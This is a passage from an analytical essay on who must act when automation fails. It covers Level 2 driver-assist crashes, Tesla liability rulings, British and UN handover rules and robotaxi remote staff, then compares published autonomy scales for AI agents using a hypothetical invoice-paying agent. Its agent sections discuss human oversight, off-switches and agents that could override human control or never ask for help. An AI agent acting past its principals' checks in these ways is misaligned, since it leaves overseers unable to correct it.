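By that time, several carmakers were using cameras that follow the driver's head or eyes. Ford's BlueCruise uses one and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. The camera did not prevent two fatal crashes in early 2024. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how two Ford drivers, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered beforehand. In both crashes, the vehicle ahead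 of the Ford had just swerved around the stationary vehicle.

The San Antonio driver repeatedly looked at the car's central screen. Ford's system timed each look away from the road, but a brief glance forward reset the timer, so a driver could spend most of the time looking elsewhere without triggering an alert. The Philadelphia driver was probably using her phone. The camera cannot distinguish looking at the traffic from looking at a phone held in line with the road. She was also impaired by a substance and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

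Ford could correct both weaknesses, and NTSB (2026) recommended improvements and federal performance standards, which the United States still lacks. But drivers adapt to safeguards. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (March 2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers, followed over time, learned the sequence of alerts and used the gaps to do other things. The Williston driver's 25 seconds of contact with the steering wheel fit this pattern. A camera is a better check than a steering-wheel sensor, but it measures where the driver is looking, and the fallback depends on what the driver has noticed.

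### Does Level 2 prevent crashes anyway?

Carmakers can argue that a system with an imperfect supervisor may still be safer than a person driving alone. Tesla said in 2017 that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and cited a government study that suggested fewer crashes (Fortune, 2017). If that were true, a fair assessment would have to weigh the fatal crashes against a larger number that Autopilot had prevented.

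Such comparisons are difficult because drivers use these systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile even without them. In 2017 the NTSB pointed out that nobody could determine the systems' effect on safety without reliable figures for how many were in use and how many miles were driven with them. In 2026 it still considered the federal crash data incomplete. For example, Ford's telematics did not transmit direct evidence of a crash, such as airbag deployment, so Ford could learn about a crash late.

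The better evidence does not support Tesla's claim. Homendy cited a 2024 IIHS finding that cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates, which led the institute to class these systems as a convenience rather than a safety feature. The finding does not show that Level 2 makes driving more dangerous. Homendy contrasted it with an IIHS result that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together cut rear-end crashes by half. With emergency braking, a person drives and the machine intervenes briefly. With Level 2, the machine drives and the person must intervene, and a safety benefit has been much harder to find.

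### When a capable car stays at Level 2

Improving the system may not solve the problem, because a driver who rarely has to step in gets less practice and has less reason to watch. It also does not necessarily raise the system's level, which depends on the maker's design intent. Tesla's Full Self-Driving handles city streets as well as motorways, but Tesla has kept it at Level 2 by naming the driver as the fallback.

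If a company is unsure whether its system can drive without supervision, classifying it as Level 2 and keeping a driver on duty is the cautious choice. But the low level also has advantages for the company. When Canellas and Haga wrote, Level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation, and whenever the system made a mistake, the company could point to the driver's duty to catch it.

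A car's Level 2 label can also conflict with its advertising. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The footage later turned out to be staged. In the same period, Tesla's manual required a fully attentive driver with both hands on the wheel. The SAE level reflects only the manual's description of the driver's role. Canellas and Haga cite a survey of 1,212 owners of partly automated cars, many of whom were willing to look away from the road or do other things while the system drove.

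### Who took the blame

After Huang's death, Tesla said the crash could only have happened because he was not paying attention despite the car's warnings. Canellas and Haga call this Tesla and Uber's standard response to fatal crashes.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of such drivers. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The assigned fallback can easily become a moral crumple zone because the manual already names them as the person who should have acted.

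The term does not settle how much blame a particular driver deserves. Huang had corrected the same fault before, and the Philadelphia driver was speeding while impaired, so both had more control than the term suggests. A court can divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer, as a jury did in 2025.

The case, Benavides v. Tesla, arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible. According to the law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman, which represents defendants in such cases, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful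 death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

The Chinese news site iFeng (2026), citing Electrek, reported that the jury put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla. The remaining 67 per cent fell on McGee. Tesla's share came to about $43 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee's failure as the assigned fallback did not relieve Tesla of legal responsibility.

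Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.

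The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects more broadly to the idea that a carmaker could have a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. If the court only reduces the punitive damages, the jury's division of fault between McGee and Tesla will stand.

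## 2017 to 2026: how road law reassigned the fallback

A jury divided the fault for the Key Largo crash six years after it happened. Lawmakers in Europe have tried to settle questions of fault in advance for cars whose users are allowed to stop watching the road. Their rules cover when a person must take over, how the car must signal this, and who is responsible for the driving until then.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the road while a suitable system is driving. They must take over without delay when the system asks them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer work as intended. These duties are close to those of SAE's fallback-ready user. The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, and the vehicle's keeper still owes compensation to crash victims regardless of fault. Germany also requires recorders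 that show whether the driver or the system was in control. *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*, a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills on Britain's 2018 legislation, says such data is likely to be critical for deciding who is liable.

### The British test for a self-driving car

Britain went further and gave the person in the driver's seat an immunity. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which does not use the SAE levels, the transport secretary may authorise a car only if it passes a "self-driving test". Its maker must have designed it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that the car's equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the car or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". A Level 2 car fails the test however well it drives, because its maker intends a driver to keep watch.

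Like SAE, the Act takes into account the maker's intent, but it also requires officials to judge whether the car can drive itself in the particular places and conditions intended. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers.

Each authorised feature has one of two modes. A "user-in-charge" feature needs someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so, while a "no-user-in-charge" feature does not. This distinction roughly matches the one SAE draws between Level 3 and Level 4.

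According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a user-in-charge must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. They need not watch the road. They may watch the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a handover request, but they may not use a phone. Someone who falls asleep breaks these rules, whereas in SAE's scheme a sleeping Level 3 user is still the fallback-ready user.

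### What the user is immune from, and until when

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light or pulls out in front of a cyclist, the user has not committed careless or dangerous driving. The protection can continue after the user takes control. If the car drifts towards oncoming traffic and the user takes over a second before a collision, the user stays immune provided they drove in that second as well as one could expect of a careful and competent driver.

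For other purposes, the user-in-charge is still the driver. The immunity does not cover drink-driving or driving without a licence. The Act also makes it an offence to switch on a feature when the car is in an obviously dangerous state, which might apply to someone who sets off with a loose roof load.

The immunity usually ends through a *transition demand*, the Act's term for the car's request that the user take control within a set time. The Act obliges the transport secretary to make rules that secure five things, as far as reasonably practicable:

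- Anyone who may legally be the user, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand.
- The user has enough time to prepare and take control.
- The car keeps driving itself safely and legally during that time.
- The car gives a further signal when the time is up.
- The car deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

Once the car has made a proper demand for the user to take over and the time has run out, the user is responsible for the driving again, even if they have not touched the wheel. They remain immune only for an offence caused by the car failing to deal safely with their lack of response. A user who sleeps through the demand has therefore failed as the assigned fallback and lost the immunity, but the car must still act as the effective fallback by stopping safely, which SAE left optional at Level 3.

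Under the other, narrower exceptions, users are liable for unpaid tolls, for where the car is parked if they choose to leave it, and for what the car does after they tamper with it so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions.

None of the exceptions covers an obvious fault that the car doesn't report. If a tyre bursts and the car issues no transition demand, a British user who does nothing appears to remain immune from driving offences, while a German driver would have a duty to act. The British user also appears to remain immune when the car fails silently, whereas a Level 2 driver would have to catch the failure.

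A user who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not run out. Someone who says the car mishandled their failure to respond need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A person who was reading when the car issued its demand to take over may have little evidence except the car's data, so their defence could depend on records that the manufacturer holds.

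The Act does not specify how many seconds the user should get to resume control. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still asking whether to set a minimum and what evidence existed on how safely people do this. NHTSA had planned to study much the same question in 2013.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on roads that physically separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version raises the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place.

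If the need for a handover is predictable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For unexpected events and failures, it must make the request as soon as it detects them.

| Time after the demand starts | What the car must do |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Show a visual warning with a sound or vibration, keep driving, and turn off any film or other activity on its screens |
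| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and add a vibration or similar signal, unless it is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not taken over |
| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights, brake no harder than 4 m/s² in normal cases, and stop in the safest place it can reach |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay put until a person drives the car away |

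At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs at least another 160 metres to stop at that rate of braking. It must therefore drive more than half a kilometre of motorway without human help. Walter Huang's Level 2 Tesla, by comparison, gave him no warning.

Regulation 157 lets the car begin to stop immediately in a severe failure, and gives a sudden loss of tyre pressure as an example. The car can therefore act as the fallback for a burst tyre, where SAE relied on the person.

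The car must also check that its driver is available. It demands that the driver take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or undo the seat belt. It must also detect at least two kinds of signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a demand to take over. So a driver who falls asleep could go up to 45 seconds before the demand.

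A driver can take over by steering, braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Just holding the wheel ends the demand to take over only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road. The Williston driver's brief touches on the wheel would not have ended the demand.

The car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, but this minimum is not evidence that people can understand a traffic situation in that time. Someone glancing at a map may need less, and someone absorbed in a film may need more. The Department for Transport calls the figure a de facto international benchmark, but when the department wrote, the UN's draft general regulation on automated driving set no minimum and left each manufacturer to justify its own.

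### Who answers for the car, and who pays

Every authorised self-driving car in Britain must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is mainly responsible in law for the car's driving while it drives itself. The entity, which will usually be a company, must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations, and must ensure that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. If the car breaks a traffic rule, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw its authorisation, and the planned sanctions include fines and orders to compensate people.

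The car performs the fallback, and the company is accountable for the car's ability to do so. The company is not itself the fallback, because no employee has to take the wheel. It will not be prosecuted for careless driving if its software runs a red light, but it commits a crime if it misleads regulators about safety.

Compensation follows a different rule. Under Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. This includes injuries to the person in the driver's seat, whom an ordinary motor policy would not compensate for a crash they caused. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer or another driver. A policy cannot exclude this liability except in limited cases, such as when the owner altered the software or failed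 to install a safety-critical update.

The victim therefore does not need to find out whether the user ignored a demand to take over or the software failed. They still have to show that the car caused the accident while it was driving itself, so insurers have asked for access to the car's data.

### What is in force in Britain

Most of this has yet to apply to anyone. The insurance rule took effect in April 2021, but it covers only cars on an official list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), which was still empty in May 2026. A car approved under Regulation 157 should normally qualify for the list if its maker designed the system for British roads, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, but the agency reviews each case.

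The 2024 Act is taking effect in stages. Its permits for driverless passenger services became available on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" or "driverless" to market a car to British consumers unless the car is officially listed or authorised (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026). The rule targets the mismatch between advertising and the driver's duties that Tesla's 2016 video illustrated. It would seem to prohibit a name like Full Self-Driving for a Level 2 car.

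The user-in-charge provisions are not yet in force. In March 2026, the government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gave late 2027 as the expected date for the rest of the Act. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. No court has yet ruled on the immunity, and nobody knows how a jury would treat a user who began to respond in the last second of the period.

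### Mercedes-Benz and the market for Level 3

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to gain approval under Regulation 157, in December 2021. Its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, went on sale in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and later in Nevada and California. Some motoring magazines reported that Mercedes would take legal responsibility whenever the system was on.

Mercedes accepted liability for defects in its product, as manufacturers already do, but did not promise to pay for every crash that happened with Drive Pilot on. It defended Germany's existing division of liability between driver, keeper and manufacturer. Buyers were allowed to stop watching the road while the system was driving, but a driver who ignored a request to take over could still be at fault.

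Mercedes later raised the system's speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but in January 2026 it left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, reportedly because of low demand and high costs. It turned instead to a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. One withdrawn product does not show that Level 3 cannot sell, but the business case is difficult. The maker has to build a car that can drive, detect its own failures and stop without help, while the customer gets some free time on certain motorways and has to stay awake. At Level 2, the maker can offer a system that works in many more places, but the driver is the fallback for every mistake.

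### Robotaxis and their remote staff

Robotaxi companies had a simpler reason to avoid Level 3, since a taxi that needs a person in the driver's seat saves no wages. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, also had a safety reason. In the early 2010s it let employees try a motorway system and filmed some of them neglecting the road, including one who fell asleep. Google concluded that handing control back to an inattentive driver was too dangerous and set out to build cars that would not need to do so.

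For such cars, the 2024 Act provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", who is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. It will be a crime to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator oversees the trip. If the offence causes a death, the maximum sentence will be life imprisonment.

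The operator's job includes much more than the dynamic driving task. A passenger may fall ill, a load may shift, or a police officer may need the car to move. The London Assembly Transport Committee reported in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that it had heard no convincing plan for protecting a passenger during an assault or a medical emergency.

Operators also employ people in control rooms to help the cars themselves. The Department for Transport distinguishes two kinds of help:

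- In *remote assistance*, a person might identify an object or suggest a path. The task must not be safety-critical, and the automated system keeps the final responsibility for how the car drives.
- In *remote driving*, a person steers and brakes from a distance. The department sees possible uses at low speed, such as moving a broken-down car to the roadside, but also risks from hacking, delays in the connection and the driver's limited view of the scene.

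The distinction matches the one Wendling drew for SAE between sending instructions and using a joystick. One way to apply it is to ask what happens if the connection drops. Whatever their job title, the remote worker is an adviser if the car waits safely or stops by itself, and the fallback if somebody could be hurt because the worker's command never arrived.

Britain's pilot scheme limits remote assistance to advice. Applicants must show that the assistance works despite the delays and gaps in coverage they expect, and have a plan for when it fails. Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles in approved areas created a similar role, the "technical supervisor". This person can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, or deactivate the vehicle, but does not have to watch it constantly. If the connection fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

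Advisers still affect safety, because a car may act on bad advice. The British government has yet to decide how many cars one adviser may support, what training advisers need or how long they may work. An adviser who handles occasional requests from dozens of cars also faces Bainbridge's problem of stepping in without having followed events.

London's first commercial robotaxi service shows that the choice of legal route can determine who the fallback is. On 3 September 2026, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in self-driving cars with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, attributes the driver's presence to the law rather than the technology. The companies had licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so the driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout.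 A permit for driverless services was already available, but no operator in London had completed even its first stage. No authority had yet assessed Wayve's cars for a driverless service, so the legal explanation does not establish that they could manage without the driver.

### Why a fair request is possible on the road

The British user loses the immunity only after a request that meets conditions set in advance. Those conditions are practical because driving is a known task. An inspector doesn't need to predict everything a car will meet to test whether it holds its lane for ten seconds after a warning, keeps its distance and obeys the speed limit.

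They also depend on the car being able to stop. Stopping usually limits the harm, because a stationary car will not run into anything, and it gives people time to come and help. Where the car stops still matters, and London's transport committee worries that hesitant driverless cars will delay buses and block junctions. But the authorities can at least describe the condition they want the car to reach.

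A safe state is harder to define for the overnight invoice agent. It could send the accountant an alert at two in the morning, but she would need far longer than ten seconds to wake up, log in and compare two suppliers. Meanwhile, the agent could make more wrong payments if it continued, or stop after sending a payment but before recording it, so that the next run pays the same invoice again. Anyone who wants to copy the British Act for AI agents, as some researchers have since proposed, first has to define a safe state for the task.

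## 2023 to 2025: the first autonomy scales for AI agents and what they measured

Between 2023 and 2025, six groups of researchers published autonomy scales for AI agents or for AI systems more broadly. Four of the six refer to the SAE levels, but none uses the fallback to separate one level from the next. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey from September 2026 (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), sorts three of the scales by whether they measure the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Of the other three, two grade the software that runs the agent and one is a guide to liability. A simple way to compare the scales is to place the overnight invoice agent on each one and look for whoever must act when it pays the wrong supplier.

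### The AI's role and the program's structure

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the earliest of the six in *Levels of AGI* (2023). The paper is mainly about measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence, but it adds a separate scale for autonomy. At Level 0 there is no AI. From Level 1 to Level 5, the AI is, in order, a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and an agent. A phone app that translates a street sign is a Level 1 tool. At Level 4, the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.

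Morris and colleagues argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible without obliging anyone to use them. For example, a learner taking a driving test will need a car with no automation even when cars can drive themselves anywhere. Capability still sets an upper limit on autonomy, and they expect Level 5 to become likely only with systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks.

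On the scale by Morris and colleagues, an invoice agent that works alone all night is at Level 5, or perhaps Level 4 if an accountant gives it feedback in the morning. They assume that a Level 5 system can recognize when to consult people, but an agent that has confused two suppliers has no signal that it should ask. They also list risks for each level, such as over-reliance and mass job losses. These are mostly risks to users and society, and they do not cover who has to recover from a failed task.

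Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. Applied to invoices, their five levels would look like this:

- **Simple processor:** the model summarises each invoice, and its output has no effect on what the program does next.
- **Router:** the model chooses between two paths, such as "pay" and "hold".
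- **Tool call:** the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs, such as the supplier and the amount.
- **Multi-step agent:** the model also decides what to do next and whether to continue.
- **Fully autonomous agent:** the model writes new code and runs it.

Their table has a column headed "Who's in Control?", which records who decides which functions exist, which of them run, and when and how. It resembles SAE's fallback column but has a different meaning. Much of the human control at the lower levels belongs to the developer, who may have written the program months earlier. In a tool-call system, a single wrong input can send money to the wrong supplier, and the human "in control" may not be there to intervene.

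Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. They conclude that nobody should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such agents could override human control. They collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under values such as accuracy and safety. This evidence supports an account of how harm could arise, but does not measure how often agents at each level fail. They count the work of finding and fixing an agent's errors among the risks, but do not specify who is responsible for it at each level.

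An outsider with access to the code can check parts of an agent's design without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers gave each application a lower, middle or higher grade for autonomy on five attributes:

- the actions it can take
- the environment it runs in
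- how freely its agents interact
- whether it consults a person
- whether people can see what it is doing

The result is a profile, with no overall level.

Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy grade for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. AutoGen can be set to ask for human input after every step, but a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers. This is similar to Sheridan and Verplank's Level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto an action. An invoice agent set up this way would ask the accountant about every payment, but would still pay if the accountant was asleep.

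The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the actions an agent can take, partly because developers add their own tools, which are hard to trace. The study covered only ten applications, so it shows that the method is feasible but not how much autonomy agents typically have.

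Cihon and colleagues describe the fallback as one of the three things that distinguish the SAE levels. They leave "fallbacks in deployment failure cases" out of their scoring and suggest them for future work, because these depend on the model and on how people deploy it. This limit is sensible for their method, since code can show that a program waits for an answer but not whether anyone is there to give one.

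### The SAE levels without the fallback column

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale directly. It keeps six levels, from A.0 to A.5, and replaces the driver with a "principal", the person or group that directs the agent. The last column of this table adds SAE's fallback for the level with the same number.

| Level | What the agent does alone | What the principal does | SAE's fallback |
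| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A.0, no autonomy | Nothing | Dictates every action | Driver |
| A.1, restricted | A single task | Directly oversees all other tasks | Driver |
| A.2, partial | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time | Driver |
| A.3, intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions | Fallback-ready user |
| A.4, high | All tasks in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight when those circumstances do not hold | System |
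| A.5, full | All tasks | Nothing | System |

The levels rise with the share of tasks the agent can do without help. SAE could divide driving into a few fixed parts and assign each to a driver or a system. An agent's work has no such standard parts, which may be why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count tasks instead. Their scale therefore has no separate column for the fallback and covers it only indirectly. The principal at A.2 has much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car. At A.3, the principal contributes to important decisions rather than standing by for a failure.

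On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the fallback for an A.4 agent is its principal, who keeps oversight "in the event of aberrant behaviour", whereas an SAE Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. They rate Waymo's robotaxi A.4 because it navigates complex roads without human control, and add that it may ask people for help in unusual cases. They do not cite its ability to stop safely when no help comes.

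A higher SAE level means a person may do less, so nobody needs to watch a Level 4 car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead treat a higher level as a reason for more supervision, and suggest that A.4 agents may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. If a person does the monitoring, they have the job that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. Someone who knows the SAE levels could easily misread "Level 4" on an agent to mean that it needs no supervision.

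Their framework describes agents by their autonomy, their efficacy (how much they can change their environment), the complexity of their goals, and the generality of their skills. They give AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the same autonomy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could use software tools. The two differ in efficacy, since AlphaGo can affect only a game. Rating efficacy separately improves on a single number, because an agent that recommends payments and one that sends them could have the same autonomy level. But efficacy describes how much damage a failure could do, and the company still needs to know who will deal with the failure.

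Lassiter and Bent cite this scale as an example of autonomy evaluations that rely on capability benchmarks. Its definitions depend on what a system "can perform", but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed their examples using descriptions of each system, without running a benchmark. Judged by its description, the invoice agent could be A.4, with the accountant overseeing abnormal cases. The A.4 definition does not require the agent to recognise an abnormal case or to wake her.

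### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. Autonomy is therefore a design decision, and even a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A weak agent can have high autonomy if its task is simple. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it works all day without supervision.

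Feng and colleagues describe five versions of one agent, each with a different role for the user, to show that an agent's capability need not determine its autonomy level. All five versions use the same model, tools and computer, and receive the same request to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
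| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, operator | Helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms, while the user plans | Directs the work and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2, collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3, consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, possibly with no way to take over |
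| 4, approver | Works alone until it is stuck or needs a password or approval | Answers, approves or rejects, and can set in advance which actions need approval |
| 5, observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off-switch |

At Level 2, an agent that hits a paywall tells the user, who decides whether to skip the article. At Level 4, it asks for a password at each login screen and otherwise skips articles it cannot open. At Level 5, it finds another way to finish its report.

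The right-hand column matters for the fallback because a person needs some means of acting to recover from a failure. From Level 2 upwards, the user loses some of those means at each step. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car still has a steering wheel and a brake pedal, while a Level 3 consultant may only be able to pause the agent and send it messages.

The approver at Level 4 comes closest to SAE's fallback-ready user. The approver can do something else until the agent reports a failure, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and that a disengaged user may approve everything without thinking. The invoice agent was confident in the match, so if it asked for approval only when unsure, the approver would not see the error. Requiring approval for every payment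 above a fixed sum would at least stop the larger payments until the accountant had looked at them.

At Level 5, the off-switch is the only control. An accountant who happened to be reading the log could use it to prevent more wrong payments, but not to recover money already sent. Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring users would need to know when to press the switch, and what should happen afterwards. An off-switch would have to put the agent into a tested safe state to do what the minimal risk condition does for a car.

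They accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified where human intervention would make the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for the user to follow, or where the agent works in a closed environment and cannot affect the outside world. An agent with access to a company's bank account is not in a closed environment.

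Feng and colleagues define the user in their framework as whoever makes the original request, which can be another AI agent. If a purchasing agent asked the invoice agent to pay a bill, the purchasing agent could also approve the payment, and both agents might be working from the same wrong supplier record. The autonomy level would be the same as with a human approver, even if no person knew about the payment.

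### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. If a new tool or a different environment invalidated the certificate, the developer would have to renew it.

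This procedure would close a gap in the SAE scheme, where a carmaker assigns the level of its own feature. It could also help evaluators decide what to test. For a Level 2 or 3 agent, they might focus on when it asks for feedback, and for a Level 4 or 5 agent, on how it makes long-term plans. Developers who combine several agents could use certificates to predict how the agents would work together. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while Level 5 agents might communicate so little that people could hardly steer them.

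Feng and colleagues also make a good objection to how AI companies set safety thresholds. Some companies test whether a system can complete a worrying task by itself, such as earning its own money. A Level 4 agent might fail that test but succeed once a user clicks "approve", which would make it about as risky as a Level 5 agent that passes.

The certificate covers only the agent's behavior. It could show that the agent stops and asks before a large payment, but the company would still have to make sure that the person who answers is awake, understands the request and has time to check it.

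### Assigning a level from the help an agent needs

A certifier needs a way to find out an agent's level. Because the same agent can operate at different levels, Feng and colleagues consider capability benchmarks insufficient. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI. The evaluator chooses a pass mark, T, for accuracy or task completion, and proceeds in rounds:

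1. The agent works without help. If it reaches T, it is at Level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions. In later rounds the user becomes more involved, one level at a time, until the agent reaches T.
3. The evaluator uses a record of the user's involvement to assign the level.

A Level 1 agent needs five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect.

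Let s(k) be the agent's score when the user gives the help typical of Level k, and let T be the pass mark. The procedure assigns the highest level k for which s(k) ≥ T. But s(5), the score without any help, is an ordinary measure of capability. The assigned level therefore seems to depend partly on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose an invoice agent handles 93 per cent of invoices correctly alone and 98 per cent with an approver. It is at Level 4 if the pass mark is 95 per cent and at Level 5 if the pass mark is 90 per cent. With the 95 per cent pass mark, a better model that scores 96 per cent alone would also move the agent to Level 5, even if nobody had changed when it consults the approver.

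A more serious problem is that an evaluation meant to limit autonomy would underestimate the autonomy of the agents that most need a limit, weak ones that never ask for help. Suppose such an agent scores 70 per cent alone and reaches the pass mark only when a person guides it through each stage. The evaluation would place it at Level 3 or below, but in use it would work through the night without consulting anyone and make many mistakes.

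Feng and colleagues could reply that they want to measure the help an agent requests, and that any built-in approval steps would stay active during the test. An agent that must get approval for every payment would then stop at its first payment in the round without help. It would reach the pass mark only with an approver, which would put it at Level 4 however good its matching was. They could add that the evaluation is an early sketch, and that a certificate would also depend on the autonomy case and the outside body's tests. They claim only that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy level separately from its capability, not that capability has no influence on autonomy.

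This resolves the objection for agents with fixed approval steps, but not for the weak agent that never asks for help. A better test for that agent would give it access to a user, count how often it asks for help, and report its accuracy separately. Feng and colleagues report no trial of their method, so it is unknown how often a level based on the help an agent needs would differ from one based on the help it requests. Both versions also require a standby user who is always available, and the accountant is not always available.

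### Liability that follows control

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) is a policy brief by Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman and two colleagues, published by the European think tank Interface with the Ada Lovelace Institute. It uses autonomy levels to help courts decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. The five levels run from simple to fully autonomous and depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments.

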